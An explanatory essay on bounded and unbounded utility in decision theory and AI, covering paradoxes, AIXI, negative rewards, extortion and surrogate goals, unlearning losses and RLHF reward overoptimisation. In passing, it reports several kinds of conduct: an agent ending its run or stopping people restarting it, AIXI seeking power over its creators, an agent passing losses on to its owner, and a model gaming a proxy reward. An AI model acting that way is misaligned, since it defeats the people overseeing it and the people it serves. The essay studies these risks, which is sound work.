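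The St Petersburg gamble shows why the axioms imply a ceiling on utility. Suppose an agent satisfies the axioms but its utility has no ceiling. Let A be a St Petersburg gamble with prizes measured in utility, and let A⁺ be the same gamble with a better prize for tails on the first toss. The agent must prefer A⁺, because it pays more if the first toss is tails and the same otherwise. But the agent also ranks A above every outcome, since a version that stops paying after n tosses is already worth n, for any n. Every prize that A⁺ can pay is therefore worse than A, so by the seventh axiom the agent can't rank A⁺ above A.

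### A ticket with no right price

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how this conflict could cost an agent money. In their example, Lin values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket that has not yet paid out. Someone across town offers her $100 plus a St Petersburg ticket on a different coin in exchange for hers. The ride costs $50, which the $100 would more than cover, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 now on offer, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

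Lin would have made the same choices whatever the other ticket had paid, and those choices were certain to leave her worse off than staying at home. If she can foresee changing her mind, she will pay $50 to avoid learning a result when given a slightly different offer.

Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It applies to any question with a finite or countably infinite list of possible answers, each with positive probability. If an agent likes B at least as much as A given every answer, it should do so before it knows the answer. If it also strictly prefers B given at least one answer, it should strictly prefer B overall. Lin prefers the other ticket given any result for her own, so the principle requires her to prefer the other ticket overall. But she also prefers her own ticket given any result for the other, so it requires her to prefer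 her own as well. She can't prefer each to the other, so she violates the principle.

Lin cannot fix this by giving the ticket an infinite price, because the ticket always pays a finite amount. If something were worth more to her than every finite sum, keeping it would be better than swapping it for the ticket, however the coin landed. The ticket is therefore worth more than any finite sum and less than anything infinitely valuable, so no price is right. Adding infinite or other exotic numbers to the utility scale does not help. Russell and Isaacs do not conclude that infinite utilities are irrational, though. An agent could rank true love above any amount of money and still satisfy their principle, as long as its utility for money had a ceiling.

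### McGee's sequence of bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss. Vann McGee (1999) constructed one against agents with unbounded utility. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents it with a coin tossed until it lands tails, using dollars to stand for units of utility.

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected gain |
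|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The bets continue like this forever, and the agent takes them all because each has a positive expected gain. Together, they guarantee that it loses $1. If tails first comes on toss 2, for example, it wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. Whichever toss first comes up tails, the agent wins one bet and loses $1 more than that on the next. If tails never comes, it loses $1 on bet 1.

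The first ten bets alone are a good deal for an agent with linear utility. They give it a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069 and otherwise cost it at most $1, for an expected gain of almost $2. Each further bet replaces the big prize with one about twice as large and half as likely. With infinitely many bets, no prize is left and the agent only loses money. If the agent's utility could rise by at most $1 million, it would reject bet 19, because it would have to risk $786,430 for a prize worth at most $1 million and half as likely.

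Arntzenius and colleagues deny that this shows unbounded utility is irrational. An agent that chooses all its bets at once can take the first ten, or the first million, and leave the rest. No choice is best, since one more bet always adds something, but many are better than taking them all. If the bets come one at a time and the agent can't commit itself to stopping, it will take every one and lose. They blame the loss on this inability to commit and say the agent's reasoning is sound.

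*Trust in Bayes* (Yudkowsky, 2008) adds that an upper limit on utility doesn't prevent this kind of problem. Suppose an agent's utility can't exceed $1, and somebody offers it 50 cents today, 75 cents if it waits until tomorrow, 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. Waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

McGee's Dutch book is therefore weaker evidence for a ceiling on utility than Lin's trip across town. Russell and Isaacs accept that an agent may be blameless when every available plan is worse than some other. This doesn't excuse Lin, who faces only two choices and has a plan, staying at home, that is no worse than any other. She could say that her earlier and later selves are like two separate players, each choosing sensibly, but that defence would also excuse people who break Savage's ordinary sure-thing principle, which has nothing to do with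 infinity.

### Christiano's proof without utilities

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gets a contradiction from even less. There is no utility function in the proof, and the agent need not be able to compare every pair of options or have transitive preferences. Christiano assumes three things:

- The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- There is an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent prefers a coin toss between nothing and the next prize to having the current prize for certain.
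- If the agent replaces every possible result of a gamble with something it prefers, it prefers the new gamble.

One gamble pays nothing with probability 1/2, prize 1 with probability 1/4, prize 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. A second gamble replaces each of these results with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement, including the one for "nothing", which becomes an even chance of prize 1. By the third assumption, the agent prefers the second gamble.

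But every coin toss has an even chance of paying nothing, so the new gamble pays nothing half of the time. It pays prize 1 with probability 1/4, which is half of the 1/2 that used to pay nothing, and prize 2 with probability 1/8. These are the original probabilities, so the two gambles are the same, and the agent prefers the gamble to itself. Christiano also shows that if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker version of the third assumption is enough for a contradiction.

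### When every action has an undefined value

An agent that takes enough hypotheses seriously faces such gambles even among its ordinary options, as de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. In this model, the agent gives an unknown environment a number as input and receives a number back. It assigns a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen, and some computable function must give a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. The agent's utility depends on the number it receives, and the absolute value of that utility must be at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every input the agent has not yet tried is undefined.

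The proof depends on how large the outputs of short programs can be. Let B(x) be the largest number output by any of the first x programs in a list of all programs. No computable function can stay above B forever, because a program could then use that function to output a number larger than B allows. The agent's minimum probabilities are computable, so their reciprocals cannot stay above B forever. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore give a utility whose absolute value is at least 1 divided by the hypothesis's probability. Each of these adds a term of absolute value at least 1 to the expected utility, much as each toss does in the St Petersburg gamble, so the sum does not converge. For computable utility functions, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

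A later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends this to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about the whole sequence of its perceptions. If its utility is unbounded above in a computable way, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The theorem does not cover an agent that cares about the world itself instead of its perceptions. An agent could also avoid the result by using an uncomputable utility function or considering fewer hypotheses, but de Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be simplest.

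A real computer can consider only finitely many hypotheses, so its expected-utility sums will be finite. This may not make the agent's choices much more consistent, because the largest terms could come from whichever extreme hypotheses it happened to include, and adding a few more could reverse its choice.

### Ways to keep unbounded utility

The simplest way to avoid the contradictions is to consider only gambles with finitely many outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, the usual justification for expected utility, covers only these. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* treats the extension to infinite gambles as a separate hypothesis. Even with this restriction, an agent can value a gamble mainly for its tiny chances of huge prizes. With prizes capped at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ dollars, a St Petersburg ticket is worth $1,001 to an agent with linear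 utility, although the chance of winning more than that is 1 in 512. Christiano also doubts that the restriction is coherent, because if a person may face infinitely many different decisions in life, their parents' choices about how to raise them already had infinitely many possible outcomes.

Another option is to treat huge claims as improbable. Suppose each planet is worth 1 unit and the probability that the universe has exactly n planets is 2⁻ⁿ. Utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is 2. An agent with beliefs like these can ignore the mugger, but it must treat large numbers as unlikely just because they are large, even when a simple theory predicts them. One objection in the discussion under Christiano's post is that if a single decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, that many people could also be living ordinary lives and making ordinary decisions. The stakes would then be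 just as large without anyone having unusual power, so a penalty on unusual power would not remove them.

An agent could also leave some options unranked. Wakker keeps all of Savage's axioms except the requirement to compare every pair of acts, and still derives expected utility, without bounding utility, for acts whose expected utility is finite. These include acts whose utilities follow a normal distribution, which no bounded utility function allows. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, likewise gives axioms that allow unbounded utility when every permitted gamble has a finite expectation. Leaving some options unranked is probably the best approach for an agent in a well-understood setting such as a warehouse. It does not help de Blanc's agent, because all of that agent's policies fall outside the set that Wakker can rank.

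Finally, an agent could give up one of the principles about infinite gambles. *Utility need not be bounded* revises how Savage's axioms treat infinite games. The new axioms allow everything the old ones did, plus some unbounded utility functions. An agent could instead treat all infinitely good gambles as equal or incomparable, which gives up Christiano's third assumption. Once its expected utility was infinite, it would then have no reason to take an extra dollar in every outcome. Christiano thinks someone committed to unbounded utility might do better to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty, but does not develop an alternative.

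### The price of a ceiling

Bounded utility avoids these contradictions, but it makes an agent extremely cautious when it already has a lot. Suppose an agent's utility for n paperclips is n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. With 999,900 paperclips, its utility is 0.9999. Somebody offers to replace them with any number the agent chooses, but there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the agent ends up with none. The expected utility of the offer is below 0.9998 however large the number is, so the agent refuses, as the CARA agent did with the warehouse gamble. Yudkowsky considers such a refusal plainly wrong and regards a bound on utility as an artificial hack.

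Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2021) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous payoffs has to accept something unattractive. Suppose an agent has 100 paperclips for certain. It can swap them for a 99% chance of 1,000, then swap that for a 98.01% chance of 10,000, and so on, each time multiplying the prize by 10 and the chance by 0.99. Each swap looks good, but after a thousand of them the agent has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of an enormous number of paperclips, and otherwise gets nothing. More swaps can make the chance as small as anyone likes.

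If the agent accepts every swap and its preferences are transitive, it prefers a minute chance of a vast prize to a certain good. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and an agent with linear utility is reckless in this sense. If the agent refuses at some point, it turns down a much larger prize to avoid a slightly higher risk, which they call timidity. A timid agent, such as one whose utility has a ceiling, would eventually refuse a swap even if each one multiplied the prize by a trillion instead of 10. The only other possibility is to approve of each swap but not of the whole series, which means giving up transitivity.

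A ceiling on utility can also make choices depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose the agent with utility n/(n + 100) counts every paperclip ever made. If there have been none, it prefers 100 for certain to a 40% chance of 10,000, because the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.396. If a million already exist, it takes the gamble, because its utility is almost linear over changes that are small next to a million. So to choose well, it needs to know how many paperclips have been made. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because an agent that cared about total human welfare in the same way might need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. A CARA agent avoids the problem, because adding the same amount to every outcome never changes its choice.

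Timidity seems the safer fault in an AI system, because a timid agent passes up gains its designers might have wanted, while a reckless one might risk everything those designers have on a remote possibility. But timidity protects people only if the agent already has something to lose, and the capped paperclip agent had little to lose when it faced shutdown.

### What the theory of ideal agents assumes

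AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the policy with the highest expected return. De Blanc's theorems pose a problem for this kind of agent, but they don't apply to the standard version of AIXI because its bounded, discounted rewards limit its total return.

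Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the return with a much wider class of utility functions, defined over entire histories of actions and perceptions. They show that an upper limit on utility does not guarantee that a best policy exists. In their example, an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes action 1, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Utility never reaches 1, but no policy is best because acting one step later always gives a higher reward. Yudkowsky's agent that keeps waiting for a few more cents has the same problem.

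Wyeth and Hutter therefore require utility to be continuous. If two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close, so events in the very distant future can make only a small difference. The example breaks this rule because an agent that never acts gets 0, while one that waits a billion steps and then acts gets almost 1, even though their histories match until then. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists when utility is continuous.

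They do not discuss unbounded utility, but their condition that utility be continuous rules it out. The agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. If utility had no upper limit, it would also have no upper limit among the histories that follow at least one of the possible first steps. The same would be true of some second step after that, and so on, giving one infinite history. That history has some finite utility, but histories that match it for arbitrarily many steps can have arbitrarily high utility, so utility is not continuous at that history.

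The ceiling ensures that AIXI has a best policy, but it doesn't prevent that policy from seeking power. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne arguing that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators gave it.

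## What changes when losses have no lower limit?

AIXI normally receives rewards between 0 and 1, so the worst it can do is earn nothing. Many practical objectives also subtract points for delay, damage or lost money, so the agent's total can keep falling for as long as the run lasts. This can give the agent a reason to end the run early. It also gives anyone who can cause large losses a way to control the agent.

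### Ending the run to stop the losses

An agent that loses 1 point at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, expects a return of −100 if it carries on forever. If it can end the episode and get 0, it does so immediately, even if its designer wanted it to keep working. Adding 2 to every reward reverses the choice. Each step now earns 1 point, so carrying on is worth 100, but ending the episode is still worth 0 because no steps follow it.

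Adding c to the reward for every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of an endless run, but only c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to that of a run of T steps, so a positive c favours long runs. With c = 2 and γ = 0.99, an endless run gains 200 points and a ten-step run gains about 19.

An agent can have an incentive to leave even when its losses are limited. Discounting limits the loss here to 100, so leaving is still better if the penalty for it is less than 100. Without discounting, an endless run of losses is worse than any finite penalty for leaving. Designers often deduct a point per step so that a robot hurries to the door of a maze. But if the door is 30 steps away and a pit beside the robot ends the run with a 20-point penalty, the robot loses fewer points by jumping into the pit. A 1,000-point penalty for the pit would prevent this unless the robot expects to need more than 1,000 steps to find the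 door.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar result for AIXI. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next perceptions can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it permanently stops perceiving and acting. They prove that an agent maximising expected return treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. A dead agent has no more rewards to add up, so no designer has to choose this value.

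The paper then considers an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided some other action has a value above zero. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

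Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself as soon as it is able to, instead of improving itself further. They accept that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself. Such an agent would also have a reason to stop people from restarting it, since every further step would bring more negative reward.

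A learning agent may also misjudge its chances of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows falls towards zero, even if the true risk stays high. AIXI observes only histories in which it survived, so it treats each survival as evidence that the environment is safe. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

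### When the worst outcome decides everything

An agent with no lower limit on its utility faces Pascal's mugging with losses as well as gains. Suppose a supplier offers it a saving worth 1,000 points, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster that would lose it 10¹⁵ points. The agent refuses because the risk of disaster lowers the offer's expected value by a million points. A CARA agent that can go into debt is especially vulnerable to this problem, because its utility falls exponentially as its debt grows.

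Threats make this worse, because a threatener can tailor the threatened loss to the agent's values. If the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the threatener will act, it will give up anything worth less than a thousandth of the threatened loss to remove the danger. A threatener who can credibly threaten larger losses can therefore demand more. The people the agent represents lose whatever it gives up, or suffer the threatened harm if it refuses and the threatener follows through.

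One defence is to put a floor under the agent's utility. Stuart Armstrong has proposed setting it so low that the world would almost certainly never fall below it unless someone deliberately pushed it there, and treating all outcomes below it as equally bad. If the floor is a million points below the agent's current position, the agent would give up at most 1,000 points to avoid a threat with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being carried out.

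An agent whose utility has a floor but no ceiling can still be extorted. One commenter on *Change utility, reduce extortion* points out that a threat to withhold an unlimited reward can be as persuasive as a threat of unlimited punishment. Another describes an extorter who lets the agent's utility rise to an enormous level and then threatens to take it all away. Having both a floor and a ceiling would prevent this. If utility can vary by at most M points, a threat with probability q can never be worth more than qM. But once a disaster had pushed utility to the floor, the agent would have no reason to stop it from getting worse.

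An agent could instead commit itself never to give in to threats. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that threateners may punish such commitments to discourage them, and would aim the punishment at what the agent really cares about. Baumann proposes giving the agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra, meaningless thing to care about. For example, an agent that values its survival might also be given a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants its money could then threaten to make such a sphere rather than to kill it. The agent might still hand over the money, but if it refused, the result would be a harmless sphere.

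For this to work, the threatener must believe that the agent has the new goal. Threatening to make the sphere must also be about as easy as threatening the original harm. If it is much easier, the agent will face more threats, and if it is harder, threateners may return to the original target. Baumann suggests letting the agent's aversion grow without limit as the sphere gets bigger, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes threatens to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. That protects the original goal, but the threatener can still demand as much from this agent as from any other with unlimited losses.

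Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would have a reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, or to delete it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to keeping the new goal, though it is unclear how to build in such a commitment. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds that a threatener may know something that makes the original goal a better target. Making the surrogate goal easier to threaten would help, but it would weaken the agent's bargaining position.

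Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. For example, a competitor might threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking a business, or to burn the $100. They aimed to make the model as likely to give in to the second threat as it originally was to the first.

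Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning the models on responses to ordinary threats made their responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. A three-step method did almost as well. It used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation. This method also had the fewest side effects. When burning money came up without a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

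The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. In every scenario, the model could only give in or refuse, and the ordinary threat had an obvious equivalent in a threat to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues did not test whether a real threatener would believe that the agent had changed its goals and would choose the harmless target.

### When the agent's losses stop but its owner's do not

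Limiting an agent's losses can cause a different problem if the people it works for have no such limit on theirs. An AI trader might have to stop when its account is empty, leaving its owner to pay the remaining debts. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a model called a survival bandit. The agent starts with a budget and repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Gains add to the budget and losses reduce it, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero.

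An agent with a budget b treats a reward R as the larger of R and −b. If its budget is 10, it treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. In the paper's main example, the budget is a user's satisfaction with an AI assistant, and the user leaves when it runs out. The reward is 10 for a satisfied response, 1 for a neutral one, −20 for a dissatisfied one and −100 for a very dissatisfied one. The assistant has three possible replies.

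| Reply | Possible rewards | Expected reward with losses counted in full | Expected reward in the last round with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The user does best with the moderate answer, but the assistant chooses the extreme one because it ignores 90 of the 100 points that a disaster would subtract.

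If the run ends with many rounds left, the agent also loses all its future rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give conditions under which an agent with a small budget and a long future prefers the action most likely to keep it running. The assistant would then ask questions until it had built up enough satisfaction to risk a moderate answer. If the budget is so large that no series of losses could use it up, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. The agent behaves in these ways even though nobody gave it a preference for or against risk.

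They also asked five language models to play a game starting with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin has an even chance of winning or losing $10, and the game stops if the player runs out of money. Over three rounds, a player who never has to pay debts finishes with an average of about $6.88 after choosing gold first and $6.50 after choosing silver first. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, chose silver. All five chose silver when the game had ten rounds.

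An owner who had to pay the debts would prefer silver in the short game too. Three silver coins leave $4 for certain, while gold followed by two silver coins leaves $2 on average. But the prompt did not say who would pay the debts, so the models that chose gold were not choosing to pass a loss on to someone else. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the test as an illustration, not a statistical result.

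Increasing the penalty for disaster does not help in this model. An assistant with a budget of 10 can lose only 10, whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. Instead, the designer has to make a safe alternative more attractive. Adding more than 8 points to the neutral response would make the assistant ask for more detail in the last round. This works because asking never leads to the same results as the extreme answer. A bonus for satisfied users would not help, because the extreme answer satisfies them slightly more often than the moderate one does. The designer should also limit the bonus for asking to low budgets, or the assistant might keep asking questions when it could safely answer.

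Making the agent plan further ahead can also help, because it then has more future rewards to protect. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer once its planning horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, so these figures don't predict how a real system would behave. If the designer can make the agent bear the whole loss when the run ends, the mismatch disappears, but the agent's losses are then as large as the owner's.

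### Training objectives without a floor

A missing lower limit can also damage a model during training. A loss is a number that training pushes down. When a language model learns to predict text, the loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct word. This loss can't fall below 0, which it reaches when p is 1. If a programmer flips its sign, training pushes down log p instead, which has no minimum.

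*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a code change at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while GPT-2 was being fine-tuned. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the KL penalty, which normally discourages the model from moving away from the original. The result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Baumann repeats Armstrong's suggestion for objectives that would still lead to good outcomes if their sign were reversed. The designer picks two excellent outcomes, scores one 1 and the other −1, and gives everything else 0. An agent would then aim for an excellent outcome whether it maximised or minimised the score, but the designer would have to specify both outcomes correctly.

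Researchers also flip the sign of the loss on purpose to make a model forget private, copyrighted or dangerous text, a method called unlearning by gradient ascent. Lowering the probability of a forgotten word from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion makes little practical difference, but it lowers the flipped loss, log p, from −4.6 to −23. Training also keeps pushing on the model at close to full strength after it has forgotten the word, whereas in ordinary training the push shrinks as the model gets the word right. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the model's weights and gradients can grow without limit as a result, and proposes keeping the trained weights within fixed bounds.

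Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent quickly reduced a model's general performance to zero and left it producing gibberish. They proposed a replacement, known as NPO, with the loss

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

for each forgotten answer. Here p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability before unlearning and β is a positive constant. The loss approaches 0 as p falls, so it has a floor. Its gradient is the gradient ascent one multiplied by a weight:

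W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight W starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. When p has fallen to 1% of p₀, W is about 0.02 if β is 1, but about 0.77 if β is 0.1. As β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classification model, the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but under NPO it grows far more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps.

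They tested both methods on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. When the task was to forget 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data made the model forget a meaningful amount while preserving most of its abilities.

Later work found that NPO can change the model too much early in training and too little later. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) points out that most weights are still close to 1 during the first pass through the data, so NPO at first behaves much like gradient ascent. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) finds that gradient ascent keeps lowering its objective after the targeted text can no longer be extracted, while NPO leaves some of it extractable.

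A floor on the loss also doesn't ensure that training stops at a sensible point. One way to make a model forget is to train it to make its predictions as uncertain as possible. Uncertainty has a maximum, but *BLADE* (2026) shows that this objective still pushes the model when it has almost reached that maximum. The paper's method sets a target below the maximum to avoid this.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, instead train the model to answer "No idea", using a bounded measure of the difference between its predictions and that answer. Training on this measure changes the model only slightly at first, when it is far from giving the new answer, which helps preserve its other abilities. They also tested forgetting more strictly, by rephrasing each question several times and counting a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version. Models trained with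 many earlier methods had forgotten less than standard tests suggested. Their own method left no correct answers on their main dataset, and little of the forgotten material returned when they retrained the model on part of it.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, are less optimistic about bounded losses. They tested fourteen unlearning methods on TOFU, including the one from Singh and colleagues. With every method, retraining on just twenty forgotten examples restored much of the other forgotten material. Their explanation is that many of these losses stop lowering a word's probability once it is unlikely, while training on the remaining data preserves some of the model's old preference for that word. These results don't directly contradict those of Singh and colleagues, because the two groups used different data and measures. Yin and colleagues scored answers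 by word overlap, which Singh and colleagues found to be a poor guide to correctness.

Yin and colleagues add a loss that keeps reducing the model's preference for the forgotten word until it is no stronger than in a model that never saw the material. This lowered average word overlap with the forgotten answers after the retraining attack from 0.41 to 0.18, but the model also did worse on material it was supposed to keep. Plain gradient ascent has no such stopping point, and it made the model useless within tens of steps.

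Before unlearning, Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, measures the model's loss on similar text it was not trained on, and uses the results to set an explicit target band. Training raises the loss on the text to be forgotten until it enters the band, and can lower it again if it rises too far. This makes forgetting a homeostatic objective, like keeping a warehouse's stock near 100 units. On TOFU, the method matched a standard method that trains on retained data ten times as often, and its results varied much less between runs than those of gradient ascent.

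On a set of news articles, the model still overshot the band. After 40 training steps, 30% of the forgotten examples were above it, compared with 47% when the target had no upper edge. Ten steps later, 56% were above it and 16% were inside. In a run with a different random seed, 93% of examples were still below the band after 50 steps. Yao therefore recommends using separate validation data to decide when to stop, instead of training for a fixed number of steps.

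## What happens when a model is trained on a reward score without a ceiling?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into a helpful assistant, trains the model to raise a score that has no maximum, much as unlearning by gradient ascent lowers a number that has no minimum. The score comes from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. It is only a proxy for what people want, and a model that keeps raising it can end up writing nonsense.

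### How human choices become a score

To build a reward model, developers show people a prompt with two responses and record which one they choose. The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number r for each response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

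P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is called the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a 1-point lead gives 73%, a 2-point lead gives 88% and a 5-point lead gives 99.3%.

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the choice people actually made. If people choose A over B 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when A scores log 4, or about 1.39 points, higher than B. If they always choose A, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that only an infinite lead fits the data perfectly. A lead of 5 points leaves a loss of 0.0067 and a lead of 10 leaves 0.00005, so a bigger lead always lowers the loss a little. In practice, the lead stays finite because training ends or an extra penalty keeps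 the scores small.

Scores can also climb without limit when people disagree. If people prefer each response in a series to the one before it 88% of the time, every step adds 2 points, and the series can always continue. The scores also have no natural zero, because adding 100 to all of them doesn't change the predictions.

Any particular reward model has a highest possible score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that such a model reads text only up to a maximum length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. Like the walls of the warehouse, this limit comes from outside the objective. Nobody knows what the highest score is, and the text that receives it may be gibberish.

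### How training raises the score

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training loop. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A KL penalty, calculated using a frozen copy of the original model, grows as the policy moves away from the original. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the loop repeats with new responses.

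The policy is therefore trying to maximise

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the original or reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the policy writes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes a response about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, and two points make it about 485 million times as likely. Because r has no ceiling, neither does this factor. Some recent training recipes leave out the KL penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

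### When a higher score means worse responses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against such a score. Having people judge every response would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of a response. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern they called overoptimisation.

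They tested two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

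Here a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly they erode. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and returns to zero when n is about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. If both curves held at every level of optimisation, gold reward would eventually fall without limit.

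Overoptimization was less severe with larger proxy models. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the original model as those of smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

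Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the errors were independent of quality and both followed a normal distribution, selecting for a high proxy score would partly favour responses with lucky errors, but the gold score would still rise.

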